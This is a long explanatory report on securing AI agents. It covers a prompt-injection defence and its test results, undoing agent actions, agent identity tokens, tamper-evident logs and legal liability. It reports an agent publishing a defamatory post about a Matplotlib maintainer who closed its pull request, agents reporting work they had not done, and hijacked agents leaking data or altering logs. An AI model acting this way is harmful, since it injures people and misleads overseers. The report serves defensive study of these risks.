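The agent can disclose private data only in ways the user has permitted, even if an attacker fully controls the model's output. This guarantee depends on the program that runs the plan and on correct descriptions of what each tool discloses, but not on any model's judgment.

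Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, and none succeeded. Against a baseline agent without protection, all seven succeeded on at least some tasks. Two other defences, one with a model that judged each call and one with a model that wrote a policy in advance, each failed to stop five of the attacks on some tasks. Not every attack applied to every task (one required a purchase with a coupon), so there were fewer than 140 real trials. The design is the main reason to believe the guarantee, and the test adds support.

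With GAAP, the agent completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than it did without protection, about as many tasks on one existing benchmark, and 10 percent fewer on another whose tasks take more unexpected turns. None of the failures on the 20 tasks came from a refused permission. Planning was a more likely cause, because the model writes some instructions before it knows what later steps will return. Across the two benchmarks, GAAP cost 2.9 times as much to run and took an average of 188 seconds per task instead of 28.

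Users answered 1.5 requests per task on average, compared with 3.8 when GAAP didn't save their decisions. The requests name the data and the recipient, which makes them easier to judge than a shell command. But people in Yan's experiment approved much of the overreach even though their prompts were also plainly worded. GAAP enforces whatever the user decides, even if the user approves a request carelessly.

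It also doesn't protect private data that the user types into the request, and an injected instruction could still make the agent do damage that leaks no private data, such as deleting a calendar. Stanley and colleagues designed GAAP for assistants whose tools have well-defined functions. A shell command can do almost anything, so the program couldn't track the data in the same way, and the guarantee doesn't extend to coding agents.

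### Undoing, compensating and final actions

Any useful agent has enough access to make some mistakes, and how much harm they do depends on whether anyone can reverse them. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for a true undo. There must be a full record of the earlier state. Whoever is responsible for the undo must already have enough access to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. A message that a stranger has read fails the last condition, even if the sender can delete it from both mailboxes.

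When a true undo is impossible, a further action may compensate for most of the harm at a known cost. Other actions are final.

| Access | The owner can undo | The owner can only compensate | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | An edit to a file with a saved copy | Stopping a long job, which someone has to run again | Deleting the only copy of a file |
| Email | Moving a message to the trash | Sending the wrong meeting time, then a correction | Sending a customer's medical details to a stranger |
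| Git | A commit that exists only on the owner's computer | Publishing a password, which the owner then replaces | Publishing customers' private data |
| Browser | Changing a display setting | Placing an order, then cancelling it for a fee | A payment that the recipient won't return |

Waghmare and Sufi use five levels instead of three, adding one for actions that change nothing and one for damage that takes a person, an outside organisation or an unlimited amount of work to repair. They classified 536 tools from 20 servers that agents can connect to. They found that 333 of the tools change nothing and that 115 of the other 203 (57 percent) can have irreversible effects.

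The figure counts tools, not how often agents use them. The labels are also drafts. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 labels with AI suggestions, the new rating matched the label in 75 cases, was more severe in 67 and was less severe in 6. Much of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might see a change before anyone reversed it, so even people who study the question closely can disagree about what counts as reversible.

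The idea of compensation comes from databases. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces it to the "saga" pattern of 1987, which splits a long operation into steps and pairs each step with another that counteracts it. If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then can't get a hire car, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. *POLAR* (2026) describes research systems that apply this to agents, including one in which a separate agent records executed actions and reverses them when a repair goes wrong.

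*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a system classify each action beforehand and require explicit authorization for those that nothing can compensate for. But it finds that current systems fall furthest short on rollback. Reversing one agent's work is even harder if other agents have changed the same data.

An undo button can also give users false confidence. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes that before a user rolls back an agent's work, the screen should show which steps the system can reverse and which it can't. Otherwise someone might restore a folder and assume that this also recalled the email sent from it. Restoring the agent's memory to a point before it sent the email also removes its record of doing so, and it may send the email again.

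### Preparing for recovery

Git keeps a version history of committed code, so a person can restore an earlier version. A harness can make changes to other files reversible by saving a copy before each change. Under Waghmare and Sufi's proposed rules, a harness that can't confirm that the copy was saved has to treat the change as harder to reverse, which normally means asking a person.

Their experiments show that restoring an old version can destroy newer work. An agent edited a file, then a person edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the person's edit every time, but a merge that removed only the agent's change preserved that edit. When both had edited the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

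The same thing happened with git and with a database. After a colleague added a commit, the command that undoes the latest commit removed the colleague's work from the branch and left the agent's in place. Deleting a table the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but also deleted a row someone had since added. These small, staged tests don't measure how often this happens, but the mistake would be easy to make after a weekend in which people kept working.

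Browsers were less predictable. When the researchers closed and reopened a tab, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't. None of the three restored unsaved text from an editor with formatting. An agent that closes tabs could therefore lose an owner's half-written message, depending on the browser and the type of text box.

Soft deletion hides data for a set period before erasing it, as Railway now does for 48 hours. It protects the owner only if the agent can't also empty the trash. Delayed sending helps only if the delay is long enough for the owner to check the email. Ten seconds may be enough for someone at the keyboard but is useless for an email that an agent writes overnight. Holding such mail until the owner has looked at it would work better, though replies would be slower.

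Staged deployment limits how many people a faulty change affects. A company with 10,000 customers might release new invoice code to 1 percent of them and continue only if no errors appear. If the code puts the wrong dates on invoices, 100 customers get a bad invoice instead of 10,000. The company still has to apologise to those 100, and a fault that takes weeks to appear will pass the first stage unnoticed.

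Backups are the last resort, and they work only if the agent's credentials can't be used to damage them. An owner can keep them in a separate account, or in storage where the agent's login can add copies but can't change or delete old ones. Owners may lose any work done since the last backup, so with daily backups they may have to reconstruct nearly a day of bookings by hand. They also need to know which backups exist and practise restoring them, as the PocketOS outage showed.

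In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to make sure they can review, audit and, where necessary, reverse what agents do. Few agents that run continuously meet that standard. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, found that rollback was their rarest capability, and that even fewer could reverse outside effects such as payments. An owner who discovers that a false entry has been in an agent's memory for a month can easily correct it, but can find the emails and payments that resulted from it only if the system recorded the connection when the agent acted.

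## Identifying the agent and recording what it did

Suppose a mail provider's log shows that an employee's account sent a customer list to an address outside the company. The login was valid, and the account had permission to send mail. The employee may have sent the list herself, her agent may have attached it while doing another task for her, or an instruction hidden in an email may have caused the agent to send it. The log entry looks the same in all three cases because the agent uses her credentials.

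NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that sharing credentials with agents undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action even if that person denies it. This can hurt the company, because an employee who sent the list herself can blame the agent. It can also hurt the employee, who may be unable to prove that the agent sent it while she was asleep.

### Separate identities and delegation

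*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) says that an agent using its user's login is impersonating that user, and recommends explicit delegation instead. The agent gets its own identity, and its access token identifies both the user who granted the authority and the agent that may use it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says an outside service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for the action.

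The process needn't differ much from connecting an app to an online calendar. For the developer whose agent had to email the team about a failing test, it could work like this:

1. The developer registers the agent with an identity service that the mail provider trusts. The agent gets its own identifier and a private key, and the service records the developer as its owner.
2. The developer logs in and allows the agent to write to three addresses until six o'clock.
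3. The identity service puts both names, the permission and the expiry time into a token and signs it. Anyone can check the signature with the service's public key, and the check fails if someone has changed the token.
4. The agent presents the token when it sends the email. The mail server checks the signature, the time and the recipients, then logs both names.
5. If something goes wrong, the developer revokes the token. The developer's own login still works.

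Revoking a token takes effect immediately only if the mail server checks with the identity service whether each token is still valid. Otherwise, the token works until it expires, which is a good reason to keep its lifetime short. Many tokens also work for anyone who copies them. NIST points to a protocol called DPoP, which requires the agent to prove that it holds a private key as well as the token.

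It isn't always obvious whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, notes that standards groups have often blurred the difference. A log entry with only the name "Claude Code" could refer to any of a very large number of sessions. The product and version help a provider look for a fault that affects many customers, but tracing a particular email requires knowing which copy sent it.

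Delegation gets harder when an agent gives part of its job to a helper. If the developer grants a set of permissions *P*₀ and the agent passes on *P*₁, the system should ensure that *P*₁ ⊆ *P*₀, so the helper never gets more access than the agent had. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one system, CAPMAS, that uses macaroons, tokens whose holder can add restrictions but can't remove them. The issuing service computes a code *s*₀ from a secret key and the token's identifier. Each added restriction *r* produces a new code from the previous one:

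*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

HMAC is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The agent adds a restriction such as "read only the test log" and gives the helper *s*₁, but not *s*₀. The helper can't work backwards to *s*₀, so it can't drop the restriction. The service knows the secret key, so it can check the token by recomputing the whole chain.

Revocation is also more complicated when several people share an agent. In VERA, another system in the same survey, an agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorization is valid. If two colleagues have both authorized an agent to use a repository and one withdraws, the agent can keep using it for the other. This avoids interrupting the colleague's work, but the person who withdrew may wrongly think the agent has stopped.

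Some proposals tie the authorization to a single transaction. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's consent as a signed mandate that contains a hash of the transaction's contents, a short code that changes if the contents change. If the user approved a $240 ticket, the mandate wouldn't match a $340 one. A mandate like this is much better evidence of authorization than a general permission to shop. The method suits purchases, whose terms are fixed in advance, better than open-ended work such as repairing a website.

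A separate identity distinguishes the agent's actions from its owner's, but it doesn't show whether the agent has been hijacked. If an agent follows an instruction hidden in an email and steals a customer list, it still uses its own valid token, so the mail server would log the theft as an action by that agent on its owner's behalf. The separation also fails if the agent can use the owner's login. NIST warns that agents running under a person's local account can impersonate that person, even if they also have another identity.

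### Labels on emails, commits and web requests

A token is visible only to the servers that check it. A colleague who receives an email from a developer's agent will assume the developer wrote it unless it has a visible label, such as a separate sender address for the agent or a line at the end. Each git commit has separate author and committer fields, so it can name both the agent and the developer. An agent on the web can identify itself in the header of each request, where browsers already give their name and version.

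Most labels that identify agents are plain text, and whoever controls the software can omit or falsify them. Cryptographic signatures make labels harder to forge, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses them to authenticate agents to merchants. But an unlabelled agent in an ordinary browser can pass for a person, so a missing label isn't evidence that a person acted.

Labels are most useful among people who aren't trying to deceive each other. At the startup Manji studied, a separate account for the agents would have distinguished their approvals from those Manji submitted by hand. It still wouldn't have shown which of the agents' approvals conveyed a decision Manji had made.

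### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with aims that included leadership in international standards bodies, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. The same month, NIST's draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked how companies might identify their agents and what information an agent's identity should include. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

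The August blog post, which draws on those responses, reports that companies and vendors agree that agents need their own identifiers and credentials. It recommends building on existing protocols such as OAuth 2.0, which many websites already use to let one program access an account on another. Consumers' agents are a harder problem because a shop has little control over the identity of a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer if they share a login. Work on credentials that link an agent to its user is still at an early stage.

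NIST published a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, in October. In August, it still described its practical guidance as planned. The law firm Hogan Lovells says in *Shaping the future of AI security* that the identity project does not aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources, although later versions might. The project therefore mainly concerns, for now, agents that an organisation runs itself.

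In August, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### What a useful record contains

An investigator needs more than the names of the agent and its owner to find out why the customer list left the company. A useful record has six parts, illustrated here with the email about the failing test.

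| Part of the record | Example | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Find the failing test and email the team", with the standing rules in force | What the owner authorized |
| Material read | The test's output, the file and the contact list | Where a mistake or hidden instruction came from |
| Tool call | The email's recipients, text and attachments | What the agent tried to do |
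| Approval | Who or what allowed the email, and what they saw | Whether a person made the decision |
| Credential | The agent's token from the developer, valid until six | Which agent acted, and for whom |
| Resulting state | The message in the sent folder, with its attachment | What actually happened |

If the harness recorded no tool call that sent the customer list, the investigator would look first at the employee or someone with her password. If there was a tool call and the agent had just read an email telling it to forward customer data, prompt injection would be the likely cause. If the agent had read nothing suspicious and the employee had only asked it to "send the accountant what she needs", overreach or a misunderstanding would be more likely. The investigator could not tell the last two cases apart without a record of what the agent read.

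Even a complete record doesn't prove why a model produced a particular tool call. The agent might have sent the list even without the hidden instruction. Investigators can test this by running the agent again with only that email removed, much as Wang and colleagues did with their rebuilt incidents. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for this test, as the PocketOS "confession" showed.

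The record should also contain the text the model received, because instruction files change and compaction can drop parts of a conversation. Summer Yue suspected that compaction had removed her instruction to wait. A saved copy of the context from just before the first deletion would have shown whether she was right. A separate entry should show the resulting state, read from the system the agent changed, because agents sometimes report work they haven't done.

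Existing logs often leave out some of this, such as the content of tool calls in the case of OpenClaw's audit ledger.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent with a shell can usually change or delete any log that its user can. It might do so without trying to hide anything, for example by deleting large old transcripts that nobody has opened to free up disk space. An attacker who hijacks the agent has a stronger motive to alter the logs, and an owner who expects a dispute might also want to edit them.

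The harness, not the model, should therefore write the record and send it to a separate machine, using a login that can add entries but can't change or remove them. The harness should save each tool call before it runs and the result afterwards. Then, if an action crashes the computer, the investigator will at least know what the agent was attempting.

A hash chain makes later changes detectable. The logging system computes a hash for each entry *r*ᵢ from that entry and the previous hash:

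*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means the two pieces of data are joined. If someone alters entry 40 of 1,000, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. A person who controls the whole log could recompute those hashes, so the system should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside that person's control. Anyone can then check the log against the hash that was sent. But the chain can't reveal an action that the harness never recorded.

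The harness's log often has gaps when an agent uses a shell. If the agent writes a script that sends two hundred emails, the harness may record only the command that started the script. The investigator then also needs the mail server's log, and matching the entries is much easier if both logs include a shared identifier.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices, including securing the monitoring systems, retaining evidence and coordinating with affected parties. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed evidence collection and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

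### What these records reveal about people

A full log of an email agent's work contains a second copy of much of the mailbox, including messages from people who never agreed to the agent's use. It may also contain passwords that appeared in a command's output. A thief who breaks into the log could learn more than they would from any single account the agent uses. A log that protects the owner in a dispute also gives an employer a detailed account of an employee's day.

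Storing hashes instead of the material reduces this risk. If the original email still exists, an investigator can hash it and confirm that the agent read exactly that text. But if someone has deleted the email, the investigator can't recover it from the hash. Hashes also protect short pieces of data, such as phone numbers, poorly, because a computer can quickly try every possibility until one matches. A company could keep the full text for a few weeks and the rest of the record for longer, but it might then discover a problem after the most useful evidence has gone.

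Identifiers create a different problem if several services can use them to link a person's activities. Flanagan points out that an agent's requests may reveal what someone is trying to do as well as what they did. A browser history might show only that someone visited airline websites, but a request to an agent could reveal that they want a cheap flight, have a medical condition, and are travelling to a job interview they don't want their employer to know about.

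Flanagan also notes that a service can sometimes check an agent's authority without knowing whose agent it is. An airline might need to know only that the agent may spend up to $400. The identity service could give the agent a different identifier for each website and keep the link to the owner private unless there was a dispute. That would prevent the websites from comparing identifiers, but the identity service would know a lot about everyone who used it.

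### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) is Scott Shambaugh's account of an incident at Matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of the project, which requires that a person who understands the change take part in any new code contribution. In February 2026 he closed a pull request from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. It had researched his past contributions and personal information, and presented some invented details as fact.

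MJ Rathbun was clearly an agent, since it complained in its post that Shambaugh was shutting out AI agents, but Shambaugh couldn't find out who ran it. Days later, the agent was still active on GitHub and no one had claimed it. Shambaugh wrote that such harassment was now possible with "zero traceability". He also estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online sided with the agent.

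The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did, and left it running for six days after the post appeared.

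Isolation and separate accounts are sensible precautions, and they protected the operator's personal data. But outsiders could see no link between those accounts and a responsible person, so the separation made the agent harder to trace. If MJ Rathbun had used its operator's GitHub login, Shambaugh would at least have had an account to ask about. An agent's separate identity aids accountability only if someone reliable keeps a record of its owner.

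It is also uncertain how much the operator had to do with the post. In the statement Shambaugh published, the operator denied ordering the attack or reviewing it before publication, and said they usually answered the agent's questions about GitHub comments with messages like "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh believes the post was probably the agent's own work, but the evidence comes mostly from the operator, who chose what to release. A complete transcript stored with a third party could have shown what instructions the agent received before it wrote the post.

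Attribution was also difficult in a much more serious case in July 2026. The AI platform Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from an intrusion and concluded that an AI agent was responsible, but did not know which model the agent used. It found out only when OpenAI said that the intruder was a group of models OpenAI had been testing, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

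### Whether identification should be mandatory

Some researchers propose that every running AI system carry an identifier linked to an accountable party. One objection is that criminals would ignore such a rule, while harmless users would have to register, pay for the necessary software and give up some privacy. Flanagan's examples include people who use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, and people looking for work without telling their current clients. Being identifiable could do them a lot of harm, and they would gain little from a rule that didn't stop criminals.

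Websites could enforce the rule by refusing agents without a valid identifier. But an agent that uses its owner's browser can look like a person, so a site that wanted to exclude every unidentified agent would have to make human visitors prove they were human, even those who don't use agents. Criminals could also steal a valid identity or pay someone to register one, which would lead investigators to the wrong person first.

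The objection is much weaker for harm caused by people who aren't trying to evade the rules. Wang and colleagues found no attacker in most of the harmful incidents they studied, and the owners of such agents would probably accept a separate account if it were the default. MJ Rathbun's operator is a harder case, because someone who wanted to run an anonymous experiment might have registered with GitHub if that had been the only way to contribute code, or might have posed as a human programmer.

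A general duty to identify every agent therefore seems hard to justify, but a service can reasonably require identification before certain actions. An agent that reads a public web page affects almost nobody, and the site may need only to limit how many requests it sends. Before an agent merges code or makes a payment, the service has good reason to ask for proof of authority and for an owner who can be found if something goes wrong. A blog host could let an agent publish under a pseudonym but keep its owner's details on file. Shambaugh could then have contacted the owner through the host while the post was still spreading.

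## Who is legally responsible for what an agent does

Suppose an accountant at a small firm asks an agent to tidy her inbox, and the agent forwards one client's tax file to another client with a similar name. Good records may prove that the agent sent the file on her behalf, but they don't establish who has to compensate the client whose file was sent.

Courts have decided very few cases about AI agents, so lawyers mostly apply older rules. In an August 2026 opinion, a US federal appeals court noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for them (discussed in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

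### What each party controlled

The client could try to hold any of five parties responsible, and each of them could have done something to prevent the mistake.

| Party | In the example | What it controlled beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| User | The accountant | The wording of the request, and how closely she supervised the work |
| Deploying organisation | Her firm | Whether an agent could work on client mail, and whether it could send any |
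| Harness maker | The company whose software runs the agent | Default permissions, approval prompts and checks on recipients |
| Model provider | The company that trained the model | How the model tends to handle vague requests |
| Tool or hosting company | The mail provider | Which permissions it offers, and whether users can delay or cancel sending |

One person or company may fill several of these roles. Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the model inside it, and an accountant who works alone is both the user and the deploying organisation. Control over what the agent can do also overlaps. Tidying an inbox doesn't require sending mail, so the firm could have withheld permission to send, but only if the mail provider or the harness offered that option.

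### Agency law

If a human assistant had sent the file, the client could rely on well-established rules. In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal. A contract the agent makes within their authority binds the principal. Authority can be actual, based on what the principal told the agent, or apparent, based on what the principal led an outsider to believe. An employer also answers for an employee's carelessness on the job, often even if the employee disobeyed an instruction. The usual justification is that the employer chose the employee, controls the work and benefits from it.

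An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. Zhang and colleagues quote the definition in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of US agency law. It describes a relationship in which two persons agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. Software is not a legal person and cannot consent, so the client can't argue that the firm is liable as an employer for the software's wrongdoing. The client has to show that the firm itself, or one of its employees, did something wrong. The accountant is an employee, so the firm would normally be liable for any carelessness in how she set up or supervised the software.

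The analogy still helps establish what an owner authorized. A human assistant told to "tidy my inbox" would probably feel free to archive newsletters but not to forward tax files. Apparent authority also fits, because an email from the accountant's own address appears to come from her. If the agent had accepted a client's proposal for a lower fee, the client could argue that the firm had made the acceptance look genuine.

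The analogy with human agents works less well for enforcement. A principal can dismiss or sue a human agent who oversteps, but software has no job or money to lose. Taken too far, the analogy could even help the firm avoid liability, because an employer is sometimes not liable when an employee does something unconnected with the job, and the firm might try to describe the software's overreach in the same way.

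Agency law also treats exceeding one's authority as a breach of duty, even if it does no damage. A human assistant who deleted a few of the accountant's junk emails without permission would have breached a duty to her, but the accountant would have no negligence claim because she lost nothing of value.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the client would have to prove that the firm owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates. California law makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of "ordinary care or skill", except to the extent that the injured person was also careless, according to *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an AI bill.

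The client would point out that the firm gave the agent permission to send mail for a task that didn't need it, months after widely reported accidents with inboxes. The firm might reply that it used a reputable product with the default settings. With so little case law, it is hard to say what ordinary care requires of someone who deploys an agent. The client could also have difficulty proving a loss. If the wrong recipient deleted the file unread, the client may have suffered no loss that a court would compensate in negligence, although the firm may still have broken a promise of confidentiality.

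A negligence claim against the harness maker would concern the harness's design, for example whether a reasonable company would let an agent attach files to outgoing mail without approval. A claim against the model provider would be harder, because the firm's settings and the harness maker's design come between the model's training and the client's loss.

### California's AB 316

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This would apply to the accounting firm as well as the harness maker and the model provider. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

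The firm could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the mistake, that something else caused the client's loss or that the harness maker was partly at fault. An earlier version of the bill did not list these defences. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other parties' fault. The final text lists all three defences. The Children's Advocacy Institute (2025), which sponsored the bill, reported that Senate amendments had removed the opposition.

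AB 316 doesn't make the client's case easier to prove, as one group that supported it acknowledged. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won by blaming an autonomous AI. The law's main effect is therefore to block that defense before any court accepts it. It also prevents the firm from using the agency analogy to present its software as an employee who was pursuing their own business instead of the firm's.

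### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The committee cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in 2024, as an example of a company trying this defence. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before the flight. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy.

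The tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot.

The case is a weak precedent for agents. The tribunal handles small claims in one Canadian province, and the chatbot gave wrong information but took no action on anyone's behalf. Still, the tribunal's reasoning would apply at least as strongly to the accounting firm, because a company that is responsible for what its chatbot tells website visitors would have trouble denying responsibility for an email sent from an employee's account.

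### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

In a product liability claim, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud, and developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, so an injured person might have claims against both the harness maker and the model provider.

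If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. This matters for agents because 67 percent of the developers in the public index Kolt describes were based in the United States.

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public can reasonably expect or than the law requires. The Directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, cover several ways in which agents fail. A manufacturer remains liable for harm from a product it designed so that it can develop unexpected behaviour. It can't make a defective product safe just by adding warnings. It also has to allow for foreseeable misuse, including mistakes people make when they aren't concentrating. An injured person could therefore argue that a harness is defective if its safety depends on users reading hundreds of approval prompts. The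 manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when an attacker exploits a security flaw that makes the product defective, which could matter after a prompt injection.

However, the Directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage. It probably wouldn't help the client whose tax file went astray.

| Harm from a defective agent | Would the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
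| It sends a client's tax file to the wrong person | Not by itself, because data leaks and privacy harm are outside its scope |
| The leak causes a medically recognised psychological illness | Possibly, as personal injury |
| It deletes the only copy of a family's photographs | Yes, because the family didn't use them for professional purposes |
| It deletes photographs that the family can restore free of charge from a backup | Probably not, since there may be no material loss |
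| It deletes a company's booking database, as at PocketOS | No, because the data were professional and companies can't claim |
| It sends a payment to the wrong account | Probably not, because purely financial loss is outside its scope |

In Europe, the client would have a better claim under data protection law, which the Directive leaves unchanged. Under that law, the accounting firm would normally be the first party held responsible, because it decides how and why to use its clients' data.

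The Directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A person harmed by a flaw in an exempt harness may therefore have no claim against its developers. A company that builds the same code into a commercial product can be liable for the flaw.

Someone who can't inspect the harness or the model would struggle to prove that an agent was defective. Under the Directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Manufacturers can defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but EU countries may restrict this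 defence, and Finland excludes it altogether.

The directive originally covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date to 8 December. EU countries have until 9 December to adopt the rules into national law. With less than four months left, Reed Smith found that three countries had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress.

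Products marketed earlier stay under the old rules, which date from 1985. It may sometimes be unclear which rules apply to an agent, because its maker can replace the model in an existing product overnight. A product counts as new after a "substantial modification". Where no other product safety rule sets the test, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. A new model could meet that definition, but a manufacturer that planned for model upgrades from the start could argue that it doesn't.

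### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading case on agents in a user's logged-in browser is about access to a website, not compensation for a mistake. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes the Comet browser, whose built-in agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. It alleged that the Assistant entered customers' accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

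On 9 March 2026 a district court barred Perplexity's Assistant from Amazon while the case continued. JOLT Digest explains that the court treated the customer's consent as separate from the website's permission, and found that Perplexity lost its right of access when Amazon withdrew permission. On this view, customers couldn't authorize an agent to enter their own accounts if Amazon objected.

On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. Its decision depended on how the Assistant communicates, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes. When the user tells it to find an item, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

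The CFAA punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person and called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." They concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with this tool, and that Perplexity had not accessed them. They were also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

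The ruling is narrow. The court assessed only whether Amazon was likely to win, based on the evidence so far, and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in tort, the area of law that includes negligence. Cooley notes that the result could differ for a more autonomous agent, or if the company's own servers communicated directly with the website. In an older case, Facebook won against a company whose systems caused messages to go out directly on Facebook's platform.

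The ruling doesn't decide who pays for the accounting firm's misdirected file, but a court that regards the agent as the user's tool would probably first consider whether the accountant and her firm are liable. The result might be different, even if the user saw no difference, if the harness maker ran the agent on its own servers and logged in to the mailbox from there, because the harness maker would then be more directly involved in sending the email.

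In McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman says he expects courts to look more closely at what agent companies do to help their users. Nobody has yet defined the point at which a court would treat the company as the one acting. Goldman recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce tickets, even though, as he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves.

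On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected another request from Amazon to block the Assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law than on hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. If the disputed statement concerns how the Assistant communicates, the accusation could weaken the August ruling, which depended on those facts.

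### Contract terms and insurance

The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access to its site through its terms of service. Those terms bind Amazon's customers, so an agent's owner may breach the contract even if neither the owner nor the agent's maker has broken a hacking law. When Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent in September, users saw a notice that access by an unauthorized agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon said Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

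Goldman sees problems whichever way courts decide. If website terms can prohibit agents, people may unknowingly take on serious legal risk, because few will check the terms of every site an agent visits. But Amazon had made its wishes clear, and websites need some legal way to keep out unwelcome visitors, especially hostile ones.

Contracts can also shift losses between an agent's owner and its suppliers. A supplier's terms might cap the damages it pays, or require the accounting firm to cover claims that others bring against the supplier. The client never agreed to those terms, so they normally wouldn't stop the client from suing the firm or the supplier. But they could leave the firm to bear the whole loss even if a flaw in the harness contributed to it.

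Under the EU Directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to reduce its liability to an injured person. A manufacturer that uses a small software company's component may still agree not to seek reimbursement from that company, since the injured person can claim against the manufacturer in any case.

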